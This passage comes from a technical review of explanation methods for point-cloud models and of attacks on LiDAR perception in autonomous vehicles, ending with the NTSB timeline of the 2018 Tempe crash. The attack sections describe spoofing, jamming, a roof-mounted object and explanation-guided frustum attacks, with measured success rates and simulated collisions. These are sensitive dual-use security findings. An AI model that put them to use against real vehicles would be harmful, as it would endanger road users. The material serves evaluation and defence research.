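The readable classifiers were less accurate than neural networks of about the same date. On ModelNet40, PointHop was 5.4 percentage points behind DGCNN, and Fractal Projection Forest was 7.5 behind PointMLP. On scans, which are more realistic, the gaps grew to 23.9 and 16.6 points, although Fractal Projection Forest did slightly better there than PointNet.

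The forest trained in about a minute, but Tan says the total was several minutes with feature extraction. The published prediction time also seems to leave out feature extraction. If extraction took even two minutes for the 9,843 training objects, it would add about 12 milliseconds per object, a hundred times the published prediction time. The forest would still be much faster than the neural networks on this laptop.

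Users can read only a limited amount from Fractal Projection Forest. Each feature has a plain definition, but six projections and 30 window sizes give 180 sets of statistics before any rotation, and no person could follow all the trees that use them. Tan instead measures how much each group of features matters across the dataset by removing the group, retraining the forest and recording the loss of accuracy. Removing any one type of statistic lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, probably because the others contain much of the same information. Using a single window size lowered accuracy to 81.9% on average.

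A user learns from this that several scales matter, but not which part of a chair led the model to classify it as a chair. The summary built into the random forest software is quicker but less trustworthy, because its ranking of the types of statistic hardly changed when Tan retrained the trees on random labels.

Prototype-based classifiers compare a new object with stored examples and choose the class of the most similar ones, so a user can look at the examples behind a label. A 2022 classifier by Arnold, Angelov and Atkinson works this way, and Interpretable3D (2024) is also prototype-based. Tan objects that the 2022 classifier still relies on a neural network to compute the features it compares. A user can see that a scan resembled a particular stored chair, but not whether the network matched the backrest, the legs or the clutter around them.

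## Tests of the explanations themselves

A prototype, a heatmap and a minimal set of superpoints can each suggest a different reason for the same label, and there is no known correct explanation to compare them with. The network's weights determine every output, but any explanation short enough to read leaves out nearly all of the calculation. Researchers therefore test for properties that a faithful explanation should have, although these tests can accept a misleading explanation or reject a faithful one.

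### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes the highest-scoring parts of the object first and records how far the network's confidence falls. An insertion test keeps only the highest-scoring parts and records how much confidence remains. For example, a network might label a chair with five superpoints "chair" with a confidence of 0.9. Explanation 1 ranks the superpoints in the order backrest, front legs, rear legs, seat, armrests. Explanation 2 ranks them in reverse. The table gives hypothetical values for the confidence in "chair".

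| Number of superpoints | Explanation 1, removed | Explanation 1, kept | Explanation 2, removed | Explanation 2, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The usual score is an area under or over the curve, which a simple average approximates. For deletion, the average drop from 0.9 is

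(0.5 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 5 = 0.72

for explanation 1 and 0.38 for explanation 2. For insertion, the average confidence is 0.70 for explanation 1 and 0.36 for explanation 2, so explanation 1 is better on both tests.

Removing a part tests whether it is necessary for the label, and keeping only that part tests whether it is sufficient. Removing the backrest lowers the confidence in "chair" to 0.4. If "stool" then gets 0.5, the label changes, so the backrest is necessary. On its own, the backrest gives "chair" a confidence of only 0.2, so it isn't sufficient. The backrest and front legs together keep the confidence at 0.7, so they are sufficient, although the front legs may not be necessary if the rear legs can take their place. Tan criticises deletion tests for checking only necessity. An explanation that highlighted only the backrest would do well in the first step of a deletion test,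 and that step would not reveal that the explanation had left out the legs.

Deletion also creates shapes absent from the training data, such as a seat with two armrests, so the drop in confidence partly measures the effect of the unfamiliar shape. Setting the coordinates to zero instead is no better. Xing and Lagniez point out that it creates artificial points at the origin as well as holes.

Suppose the replacement points disrupt the network so much that its confidence falls to 0.1 as soon as any superpoint is replaced. Every ranking then scores 0.82 for deletion and 0.26 for insertion. When all methods score similarly, high for deletion and low for insertion, the replacement points may be responsible.

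The choice of replacement value can even reverse the result. Tan overwrote the highest-scoring pixels to test explanations of a network that recognizes handwritten digits. When the replacement value was zero or the highest value in the dataset, random explanations scored better than Integrated Gradients with any baseline.

One remedy is to delete the same parts from the training data and train a new network, so that the damaged shapes are no longer unfamiliar. Tan objects that this tests a different network from the one the explanation describes. This matters for Levi and Gilboa's influence scores, because DGCNN was almost equally accurate when trained on the most influential points and on the least influential ones. A retraining test would make these scores look worthless, even though they correctly count what each point supplied to the original network.

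### Tests that leave the object whole

Another test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers and generates a new explanation for the same object. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot depend on what the network learned. The autoencoder's synthetic bed and the random forest's ranking of features, both described above, failed tests of this kind.

Passing this test is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because a wrong explanation can also depend on the weights. For example, FBI scores change with the weights, but they rank the wrong point first in the toy network.

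Randomisation tests are harder to interpret for point clouds. Any weighted sum of x, y and z, even with random weights, is largest at a point on the outer edge of the cloud. An untrained PointNet may therefore favour outer points, just as a trained one does. Explanations could then look alike before and after randomisation because of the object's shape, and an experimenter would have to separate this effect from a real failure of the explanation method.

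Stability tests make a small change to the input and check that the explanation stays about the same. An explanation that always highlights the top tenth of an object is very stable but gives no information about the network. If the network is unstable, a faithful explanation should change. Tan and Kotthaus changed the label PointNet predicted by moving a single point, and an explanation that stayed the same afterwards would have missed the reason for the new label.

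Researchers often test explanations of image models by measuring whether the highest scores fall on the labelled object rather than the background. Tan notes that this test doesn't account for models that rely on something other than the object. If a classifier recognises chairs in ScanObjectNN by the desks behind them, an explanation that correctly highlights a desk fails the test. On ModelNet40 the test is meaningless, because every point belongs to the object and any explanation would get a perfect score. Li and colleagues also note that point clouds typically lack the clear boundary between object and background that images often have.

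A more direct approach is to build a task for which the correct explanation is known. Tan created tables in which a logical rule determined the label from a few chosen columns, and trained a small network to 100% accuracy on them. The correct attribution was 1 for the chosen columns and 0 for the others. This works only if the network needs all the chosen columns, so Tan made sure that no smaller set was enough to determine the label. Wang's tasks with altered arms apply the same idea to point cloud sequences.

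*SE3D* (2024) tested explanations of 3D convolutional networks on modified versions of ShapeNet, ScanNet (indoor scans) and BraTS (brain scans), and found their quality insufficient. These networks process grids, so the result does not directly apply to point cloud models. Tests with known answers are also limited more generally, because an explanation method that succeeds on a simple artificial task may fail on a network that has learned 40 classes.

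Finally, researchers can ask people to rate explanations. Tan considers this the most direct way to find out whether an explanation makes sense to its users, but lists as drawbacks its high costs, poor reproducibility and disagreement between experts and non-experts. Ratings also measure how plausible an explanation looks. A viewer who expects a chair to be recognised by its backrest would probably prefer a picture that highlights the backrest, even if the network had used the desk.

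### A benchmark of explanation methods

*A Cross-Domain Benchmark of Intrinsic and Post Hoc Explainability*, published in the Journal of Imaging in 2026, compared explanation methods on three datasets, of which only ScanObjectNN was processed as point clouds.

| Dataset | Form of the input | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| MosMed, chest CT scans in four classes of COVID-19 severity | volume | MedicalNet, ResAttNet-3D |
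| ModelNet40 | 32 × 32 × 32 voxels | VoxNet, ResAttNet-3D |
| ScanObjectNN | 1,024 points | PointNet++ |

The benchmark applied Integrated Gradients, saliency, occlusion and Grad-CAM to MedicalNet, VoxNet and PointNet++. Integrated Gradients used a baseline of zeros. Saliency uses the size of the gradient at each point. Occlusion sets small groups of points to zero and records the loss of confidence. Grad-CAM weights the features of an intermediate layer by their gradients. In PointNet++ this layer has fewer points than the input, so software spreads the scores to nearby input points. The built-in attention maps of ResAttNet-3D served as a fifth kind of explanation, but that model's design does not work with point clouds.

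Three measures, none of which needs a known correct explanation, determined the scores:

- Correctness is the area over a deletion curve. Higher values mean that confidence falls further when the highest-scoring points are replaced.
- Completeness is the area under an insertion curve. Higher values mean that the highest-scoring points preserve more of the confidence.
- Compactness is the number of points that score at least 0.5, on a scale where the highest possible score is 1, divided by the size of the input.

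The published table gives these scores for PointNet++, which had an accuracy of 84.5%:

| Method | Correctness | Completeness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.622 | 0.101 | 0.0974 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.633 | 0.103 | 0.0011 |
| Occlusion | 0.593 | 0.104 | 0.0478 |
| Saliency | 0.628 | 0.103 | 0.0020 |

The methods barely differ in correctness and completeness. The benchmark compared them using the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all scores together and checks whether some methods tend to rank higher than others. The p-value for completeness was 0.9998, showing no sign of a difference. For correctness it was 0.031, below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the effect size was only 0.011. Mann–Whitney tests then compared the methods in pairs, with a stricter threshold to account for the number of comparisons. The significant differences listed for ScanObjectNN were all in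 compactness.

These tests treat the groups of scores as independent, but all four methods explained the same objects. A paired test would compare the methods object by object and could detect smaller differences. The sample size is also unclear. The paper describes up to five objects per class, or at most 75 for the 15 classes of ScanObjectNN, but elsewhere gives about 200 objects per dataset. Calculating the sample size from the test statistics with the usual effect size formula gives about 136 objects per method.

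Every method scored high on correctness and low on completeness, as would happen if the replacement points were harmful. The benchmark set the confidence for an empty input to zero without running the network on one, and it replaced points with zeros, assuming that zeros represent an absence of structure. That assumption is doubtful, because PointNet confidently labelled an all-zero cloud "guitar". PointNet++ may react differently, but its completeness of about 0.10 means that its confidence stayed very low until most of the original points were restored. Missing points alone are unlikely to explain such low confidence, because in Ben Jmaa and Chaieb's tests accuracy fell most steeply only in very sparse clouds.

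The published comparison does not include a random ranking of the points, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.633 is a good score for correctness. If random rankings also scored about 0.6, the four methods would have shown no ability to find important points.

The methods do differ in compactness, the share of the input that scores at least 0.5. Assuming an input of 1,024 points, about one point reaches that score with Integrated Gradients and about 100 do with Grad-CAM. Neither result is clearly better, because a viewer can learn little from one point about which part of a chair mattered, and a tenth of the cloud could be a whole backrest or scattered fragments. On ModelNet40, Grad-CAM's compactness was 21.8, although a share of the input cannot exceed 1. The formula counts high scores in all voxels but divides by the number of occupied ones, so high scores in empty space can push the ratio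 far above 1.

The paper also contradicts itself:

- Its results section ranks Grad-CAM first for correctness on all datasets, but its table has Integrated Gradients first on all three.
- The text gives completeness on ScanObjectNN as 0.55 to 0.60, compared with about 0.10 in the table.
- By the formula, a lower compactness value means a more focused explanation, but the caption of one chart states the opposite.

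The later discussion of the results mostly agrees with the table, which is why the figures here come from it.

The benchmark's main conclusion is that no explanation method is best everywhere. In its results table, the best method varies more by measure than by dataset. Integrated Gradients had the highest correctness on all three datasets, while Saliency had the highest completeness on the CT scans and Occlusion on the other two. ResAttNet-3D's attention maps had the lowest correctness on both datasets where they were available, at 0.24 and 0.40. But the other methods were applied to a different network, which may account for part of the gap.

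For point clouds, the evidence comes from one network, PointNet++, on one dataset of indoor objects. These four methods score almost the same there when the replacement points are zeros, but that result doesn't justify choosing one of them for DGCNN, a point transformer or a LiDAR detector. The comparison also leaves out methods designed or adapted for point clouds, such as LIME-3D, FBI and InfoCons.

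### Tan's four criteria

Tan proposes four more criteria, each in response to a weakness of the existing tests. The experiments for the first two, an uninformative baseline and stability under pruning, used tabular data and images, so they provide no evidence about point clouds.

#### An uninformative baseline

Integrated Gradients and deletion tests both need an input that represents missing information. Tan proposes the input that makes the network as uncertain as possible, measured by the entropy of its class probabilities:

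baseline = argmax H(x)

H uses the same formula as in the refocusing method, with class probabilities in place of shares of influence. With 40 classes, entropy peaks at ln 40 = 3.69, when every class has a probability of 1/40. PointNet classifies the all-zero cloud as "guitar" with 99.2% confidence, so the cloud's entropy is at most about 0.08, which makes it far from uninformative by this definition.

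In Tan's artificial tables, the baselines that gave the most accurate attributions were close to the point of highest entropy. On images, where the correct attributions are unknown, the new baseline had a small advantage. With KernelSHAP, its average score in a deletion test was 0.593, compared with 0.582 for a baseline of zeros and 0.157 for random explanations.

Such a baseline would be harder to use for point clouds. Integrated Gradients moves each input point along a line to a baseline point, but the points of two clouds have no natural pairing, and different pairings could give different attributions. A deletion test would replace some points of a chair with points from the high-entropy cloud. The network's prediction may be uncertain for the complete high-entropy cloud but not for a few of its points mixed with half a chair, because max pooling would take the largest value of each feature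 across both sets of points.

#### Stability under pruning

Pruning removes the parameters that contribute least to a network's output, usually to make the network smaller. Tan reasons that if accuracy hardly changes and most parameters stay the same, the explanations should stay nearly the same. Tan compares the feature scores from before and after pruning using their rank correlation, the share of scores with the same sign, and the overlap between the highest-scoring features.

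Tan pruned networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Most of the popular explanation methods gave noticeably different explanations after pruning, even when the pruned network performed about as well as before.

FBI fails this test on the toy network because its scores include features that never affect the label. The classifier does not use features 2 and 3, so removing them leaves the label unchanged for every input. However, the FBI scores of points A, B, C and D change from 1.2, 1.8, 1.1 and 1.0 to 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1. B falls from first to third, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is only 0.4.

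In a trained network, the result is harder to interpret. Two networks can have the same accuracy but compute their answers differently, so a change in the explanation may accurately reflect a real change in the calculation. Tan reduces this problem by leaving most parameters unchanged, but does not eliminate it.

#### Sensitivity consistency

Sensitivity consistency addresses the deletion test's failure to notice important features that an explanation leaves out. The procedure is as follows:

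1. It changes many random selections of input features or network parameters.
2. After each change, it runs the network again and generates a new explanation.
3. It combines the results into two maps, one of how strongly each feature or parameter affects the prediction and one of how strongly it affects the explanation.
4. It calculates the correlation between the two maps.

If a chair's legs affect the prediction but changing them hardly affects the explanation, the correlation falls. The drop would show that an explanation highlighting only the backrest had missed the legs.

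For a point cloud, the experimenter would still have to decide how to change a region without creating a strange shape. Computing time is another obstacle, because each change requires a new explanation. With 1,000 changes per object, Integrated Gradients on PointNet would take about 40 seconds at the speed Levi and Gilboa measured. LIME-3D, at 4.5 seconds per explanation, would take 75 minutes.

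#### Generalisability

The fourth criterion uses no altered inputs. Tan trains a generative model on pairs of inputs and explanations, then tests how well it predicts the explanations for new inputs. The reasoning is that explanations should be easier to predict if the method captures a regular relationship than if it produces arbitrary patterns.

This test keeps objects whole, so it cannot turn a chair into a stool. But a method can score well by being regular, even if it isn't faithful to the network. For example, a method that always highlighted an object's highest points would be easy to learn but useless as an explanation. If a network relied on different parts of similar chairs, a faithful method would be hard to learn and would score poorly.

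### Whether explanations help people

None of these measures tests whether a person can use an explanation to find a fault or predict an error. *A Cross-Domain Benchmark of Intrinsic and Post Hoc Explainability* included no human evaluation and lists the lack of correct explanations marked by experts as a limitation.

Some explanations have pointed to a fault, such as those of LIME-3D's bathtub taps, the plants in vases and the bench labelled "sofa". In each case, the people who interpreted the explanation had also developed the method, so they knew what its pictures meant and could choose which examples to publish. The examples do not show how often the same method would mislead someone, or whether a person who saw only the misclassified objects would have found the fault just as quickly.

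A controlled study could show participants scans, give half of them the explanations as well, and ask everyone to predict which labels are wrong. Both groups would need to see the network's confidence, because people can already predict many errors from it, and an explanation is useful for this task only if it improves on those predictions. In the ModelNet40-E tests, confidence was a much poorer guide to errors under heavy noise. An explanation could therefore add more there, but it may also become less reliable when the input is noisy.

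Without such a comparison, it is unknown whether explanations help users reject wrong labels or make them more willing to accept any label that comes with a convincing picture. A study with classifiers would also not show whether explanations help someone reviewing a full driving scene, where the model may have missed a pedestrian entirely, leaving no prediction to explain.

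## Experiments with real sensors and full driving scenes

Most of the results so far come from classifiers tested on single objects, but a vehicle's detector has to work on a whole street scanned by a real sensor.

### From one object to a street

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, cite an estimate that a car just ahead of the sensor spans about 15 degrees and returns about 2,000 points. LiDAR beams are a fixed angle apart, so at ten times the distance, the car's angular width and height each shrink to a tenth and it returns about 20 points, or fewer if something partly blocks it.

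A detector proposes many boxes, scores them, and discards duplicates and boxes with low scores. Researchers count an object as found if the overlap between a reported box and the true one reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose a car occupies 4 by 2 metres and the detector places its box one metre too far forward. The boxes share 6 of the 10 square metres they cover together, so the overlap is 0.6. The car counts as found at a threshold of 0.5 but missed at 0.7. The studies below use thresholds ranging from any overlap at all to 0.7, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

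A vehicle also tracks objects from one scan to the next and usually has cameras, so an error in one scan may not affect how it drives.

### Laser signals that add points

LiDAR calculates distance from the time a pulse takes to return, so a pulse from another laser can register as a surface that does not exist. Researchers call this spoofing. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, found that simple spoofing rarely fooled a neural detector, so they searched for patterns of false points that would. Their equipment could add about 60 points to scans from a Velodyne VLP-16 sensor. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) reports that the attack created an obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead in Baidu's Apollo driving software, and *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) lists its claimed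 success rate as 75%. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) raised the number of points to 200 and removed the need for access to the network's internals.

Both studies assumed that an attacker could not add enough points to imitate a whole nearby car and therefore had to exploit a weakness in the network. Sato and colleagues disproved this assumption by adding more than 6,000 points to VLP-16 scans from up to 10 metres away. A detector that reports a car from such data is interpreting its input correctly, so making the network more robust would not solve the problem.

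The assumption that an attacker can arrange false points in a chosen shape also fails for newer sensors. Of the sensors Sato and colleagues measured, only the VLP-16 allowed this. Newer models randomise the timing of their pulses or give the pulses a recognisable pattern, called a fingerprint. Manufacturers introduced both features to prevent interference between neighbouring LiDARs, not to stop attackers.

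| Sensor | Protective feature | False points added |
|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | none | 6,523 |
| VLP-32c | none | 9,711 |
| Horizon | random timing | 19,182 |
| Helios | random timing | 3,203 |
| L515 | random timing | 321 |
| OS1-32 | random timing | 28 |
| XT32 | fingerprint | 113 |

These counts do not show which sensors are safer. The Horizon recorded the most false points, but they were scattered at random depths and did not form an object. The OS1-32 recorded few because the researchers had no suitable laser for its wavelength, so its low count does not show that it is protected.

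To estimate the effect on detectors, Sato and colleagues added a false car to a KITTI driving scene at 15 distances and shifted its points by the errors they had measured. Without random timing, five detectors trained on KITTI reported the false car in 80% to 100% of cases. With random timing, the averages fell to between 16% and 34%.

The training data made even more difference than the architecture. PointPillars is a widely used detector that divides a scene into vertical columns. With random timing, it reported the false car in 10% of cases when trained on Apollo's private data, 16% on Waymo, 30% on KITTI, 90% on Lyft and 100% on nuScenes. The Lyft and nuScenes versions could report a car from as few as 10 randomly chosen points, so it was easy to make them report a false car but harder to hide a real one from them. The Waymo and Apollo versions had the opposite strengths, so a single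 robustness score would conceal the trade-off.

### Laser signals that remove points

Sato and colleagues also overwhelmed sensors with pulses, so that random points replaced the real returns. This works even on sensors that randomize their timing, because the attacker does not need to predict when the sensor will fire. In a test with real vehicles, Apollo's version of PointPillars missed five cars for more than ten seconds.

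The next experiment simulated a car, controlled by Apollo, driving towards a stationary one at 40 km/h. When the attack began at least 18 metres away, the moving car crashed in all ten runs with the VLP-16, the VLP-32c and the Helios. It never crashed with the XT32, which uses fingerprinting, although the attack hid the stationary car in up to 32% of single-scan tests. The tracking software probably kept tracking the stationary car through scans where the detector missed it.

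In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues got around this protection with a modified attack, described in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. It removed 96% of the points in a limited part of the XT32's view, and all of them for the AT128, which also has fingerprinting. They also tested attacks at realistic speeds. Earlier physical experiments had reached at most 5 km/h relative to the attacker and a range of 15 metres. In the new tests, a person drove a car at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, and the attack began about 110 metres away.

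The table gives results at 60 km/h. "Detected" is how often the detector found the pedestrian without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian (m) | Horizon: detected (%) | Horizon: attack success (%) | AT128: detected (%) | AT128: attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 50 | 85 | 32 | 27 |
| 10–20 | 100 | 85 | 50 | 72 |
| 20–30 | 100 | 96 | 49 | 50 |
| 30–40 | 100 | 100 | 53 | 87 |
| 40–50 | 89 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
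| 50–60 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 60–70 | 76 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The Horizon results are strong evidence that the attack works on a moving car. The AT128 results are harder to interpret, because the detector often missed the pedestrian even without an attack, including 51% of the time at 20 to 30 metres. If "attack success" means that the detector missed the pedestrian, the attack made no visible difference at that distance.

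The attack is still dangerous at longer range. Sato and colleagues give a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. A one-second delay adds 17 metres, so the vehicle would need to detect the pedestrian from about 37 metres away. At that distance, the AT128 attack succeeded 87% of the time.

They also attacked a small vehicle that drove itself using Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car. When they removed the inflatable car's points, the vehicle hit it at about 5 km/h. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a wall that did not exist. These were the first such tests on a vehicle under software control, but the vehicle used an older sensor, the VLP-32c, and Autoware found objects by grouping nearby points instead of using a neural network. The crash therefore shows that missing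 points can cause a collision, but provides no evidence about neural point cloud models. None of the tests combined high speed, a newer sensor and software control.

*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) uses false points to mislead a system's estimate of its own position, and detects the attack by comparing that estimate with data from motion sensors. *ATLAS* (2026) simulates added and removed points over time, so that researchers can compare detectors without a laser. Because a jammed sensor's points are nearly random noise, *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) reconstructs the scene from the full waveform, the record of returning light from which the sensor normally extracts points. A model that receives only coordinates would have little information from which to reconstruct the scene.

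### Attacks without a laser

In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu and colleagues (2020) designed an attack that needs no laser, only an object placed on a car's roof. According to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World*, the object hid the whole car from LiDAR detection with an 80% success rate. Tu and colleagues calculated how the object would reflect the sensor's beams and added those points to recorded KITTI scans. Unlike most attacks on single digital objects, this method accounts for what a sensor can detect, but the experiment did not use a printed object on a real car.

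Mirrors can also cause sensor errors, because a reflected beam produces points where no surface exists. *MirrorGuard* (2026) presents software that removes these points. Its thresholds were set in a simulator and also worked unchanged on a real sensor. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) investigates electromagnetic interference with a LiDAR's internal circuits rather than with the light it receives.

### Explaining a detector

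Explanation methods also need changes to work on scenes. *OccAM's Laser* (Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues, 2022) explains individual detections by repeatedly removing random parts of the scan, running the detector on the rest, and comparing the resulting boxes with the original one. A point scores highly if the detector tends to reproduce the original box when that point is present. The method uses only the detector's outputs, but it needs an original detection for comparison, so it cannot explain why the detector missed a pedestrian.

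You, Xu and Demetriou (2026), in *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, combine attributions from many scenes into one map for each class:

1. They move a car's points in 25 steps from one corner of the surrounding region to their real positions, leaving the rest of the scene unchanged.
2. At each step, they calculate gradients for the predicted box that best matches the car, and combine them as in Integrated Gradients.
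3. They align the car with a standard grid seen from above, with cells about 10 centimetres wide, and add up the attributions in each cell.
4. They add the grids from all scenes.

They applied this to two detectors, PointPillars and SECOND, using 7,481 KITTI scenes and 34,149 nuScenes samples. For cars 5 to 8 metres ahead, most of the high scores lay along the edges. PointPillars relied most on the left corner, while SECOND relied most on an L-shaped region.

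You and colleagues then divided the sensor's view into slices one degree wide and simulated removing or displacing the points in the highest-scoring slices first. On KITTI, PointPillars detected no cars after they altered 30 slices. When they chose slices at random, they had to alter all 50 slices in the region around the car to get the same result. They also compared the map with simulated versions of two earlier attacks aimed at the centre of each object.

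| Objects and dataset | Slices altered | Hidden using the map (%) | Hidden by shifting central points (%) | Hidden by removing central points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, nuScenes | 20 | 96.55 | 78.29 | 73.47 |
| Pedestrians, KITTI | 3 | 97.00 | 74.25 | 73.61 |

The experiment also tests the explanation by deletion, and it includes the random ranking that the 2026 benchmark of explanation methods lacked. Deletion is less artificial here than on a complete digital model of a chair, because a lamp post can hide a similar slice of a real car and detectors are trained on many partly hidden cars.

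The results for cars support You and colleagues' claim that detectors depend on small regions. On nuScenes, 10 slices chosen with the map did as much harm as 20 in the centre. The pedestrian result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person half a metre wide spans only 2.9 degrees at 10 metres, so three slices can cover the whole person. The central attacks are also a weak comparison, since the map gives the centre of a car low scores. A simple rule that starts at the edges would be a harder test.

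The maps also transfer between detectors. SECOND's own map hid 88.12% of cars from SECOND, but the PointPillars map hid 94.84%. You et al. interpret this as a shared weakness. However, the result also casts doubt on the faithfulness of SECOND's map, which should show what SECOND relies on better than a map made from a different network. The maps may partly record where LiDAR points usually fall on cars.

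Detecting that an object is missing from a scan is also difficult. You et al. tested a method that looks for the empty "shadow" an object leaves behind it. It raised false alarms in 4,561 of 7,481 unaltered scenes (61%), mostly because it misclassified sparse background as shadows.

### When a camera and a LiDAR disagree

Vehicles often combine LiDAR with cameras (fusion) in the hope that one sensor will find what the other misses. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera detector, StreamPETR, and a LiDAR detector, TransFusion-L, separately on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which detectors found each of 187,544 objects.

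| Distance (m) | Both (%) | Camera only (%) | LiDAR only (%) | Neither (%) | Leading factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 70.9 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 5.2 | number of LiDAR points |
| 10–30 | 46.2 | 11.3 | 22.8 | 19.7 | type of object |
| 30–50 | 30.2 | 7.7 | 26.9 | 35.2 | size of object |
| over 50 | 19.1 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 58.3 | distance |

The two detectors miss the same objects more often than they would by chance. Between 10 and 30 metres, the LiDAR detector missed 31.0% of objects and the camera detector missed 42.5%. If these failures were independent, both would miss 0.310 × 0.425 = 13.2% of objects, but both missed 19.7%. A safety calculation that multiplied the two error rates would therefore underestimate how often both detectors miss an object. Some objects, such as small, partly hidden pedestrians, are probably difficult for both sensors.

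The type of object also affects which sensor finds it. The camera detector was the only one to find 16.8% of traffic cones and 2.9% of trucks. The LiDAR detector was the only one to find 24.2% of trucks, probably because a large surface still returns some points from far away.

To identify the leading factors, Cao and colleagues trained a separate model built from decision trees to predict which of the four outcomes would occur. Its inputs included the object's distance, direction, size, type, visibility and number of LiDAR points. They used Shapley values, the method behind SHAP, to calculate how much each input contributed to each prediction. They compared each object only with others in the same distance range, because a nearby truck with hundreds of points is a poor reference for a pedestrian 45 metres away.

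Pooling all distances hid how the rankings changed between ranges. In the pooled data, the number of points ranked first and distance second, but distance ranked only fourth within 10 metres and first beyond 50 metres. Its first place beyond 50 metres may be partly because this range has no upper limit, so distance varies more there. The combination of distance and few points also mattered more than the object's direction alone.

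These factors explain the decision-tree model's predictions, not how the two detectors work. They describe the conditions in which failures occur, and changing one would not necessarily prevent a failure. The decision-tree model was least accurate for objects that only the camera found, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.45 out of 1.

The study counted only missed objects, not false detections, and its data did not include weather or lighting. Most results come from one pair of detectors. On KITTI and Waymo, too, pedestrians were more likely than cars to be found only by the camera, but the full breakdown by distance comes from nuScenes alone.

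Cao and colleagues used the patterns to guide how much four fusion detectors relied on each sensor at each location. This raised mean average precision by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. Fusion is a limited defence against attacks, since an attacker could target both sensors. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) examines coordinated attacks on a camera and a LiDAR.

### How far single-object results apply to scenes

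Attacks that depend on exact coordinates are unlikely to transfer to real sensors. In tests on digital objects, PGD often moved each coordinate by at most 0.01 on an object with a radius of about 1, which is equivalent to about 2 centimetres on a car 4.5 metres long. Sato and colleagues' equipment placed points in the VLP-16's data with errors of about 10 centimetres within a scan and 35 centimetres between scans. Their attacks succeeded by changing thousands of points at once, so a model's resistance to tiny shifts is weak evidence that it would resist these attacks.

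Existing certificates offer little protection against the physical attacks, which removed nearly all of an object's points. PointCert can guarantee a label only if at most 2% of the points are deleted. A certificate could not restore the lost information, so a vehicle would need to recognise that its sensor had failed and slow down.

Results for sparse objects also differ between digital models and street scans. DGCNN, trained on full ModelNet40 clouds, classified only 4.6% of objects correctly from 64 points, yet PointPillars, trained on nuScenes, could detect a car from 10. The tasks differ, since the detector only had to report a box overlapping the car, while DGCNN had to choose among 40 classes. But street scans used for training also include many distant cars with few points, so a classifier's failure on thinned digital objects is weak evidence that a detector trained on such scans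 will fail at long range.

Training also matters for detectors in driving scenes. On ModelNet-C, a change in training improved DGCNN more than redesigning the architecture did. In Sato and colleagues' tests, the choice of training data determined whether PointPillars usually ignored a false car or always reported it. Results for a named architecture are therefore of little use in judging a deployed detector unless its training data are also known. Reliability also depends on the sensor, an effect that tests on ModelNet40 cannot measure. When the simulated removal attack began at least 18 metres away, the car crashed in every run with the Helios and in none with the XT32.

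## Public records of failures in vehicles on the road

After a crash on a public road, investigators have to work backwards from whatever the vehicle recorded, whereas researchers who stage an attack on a sensor know what they changed and can compare the detector's output with and without the attack. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents and determines their probable cause. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees recalls, in which the manufacturer describes the defect. NTSB reports usually give far more detail than recall filings. The report on a fatal crash in 2018 traces the output of the vehicle's recognition software in steps of a second or less.

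### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Experimental software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was controlling the car, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The car had a Velodyne LiDAR on its roof, eight radars and a set of cameras. The software combined their data and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".

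The table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The first label came from radar and all the others from LiDAR.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
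| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | along the car's own lane |

The radar first detected the woman when she was about 107 metres ahead. Based on the car's recorded speed, she was about 99 metres ahead when the LiDAR detected her, close to the limit of its stated range of "over 100 meters". The system therefore detected her early, but its software never labelled her as a pedestrian.

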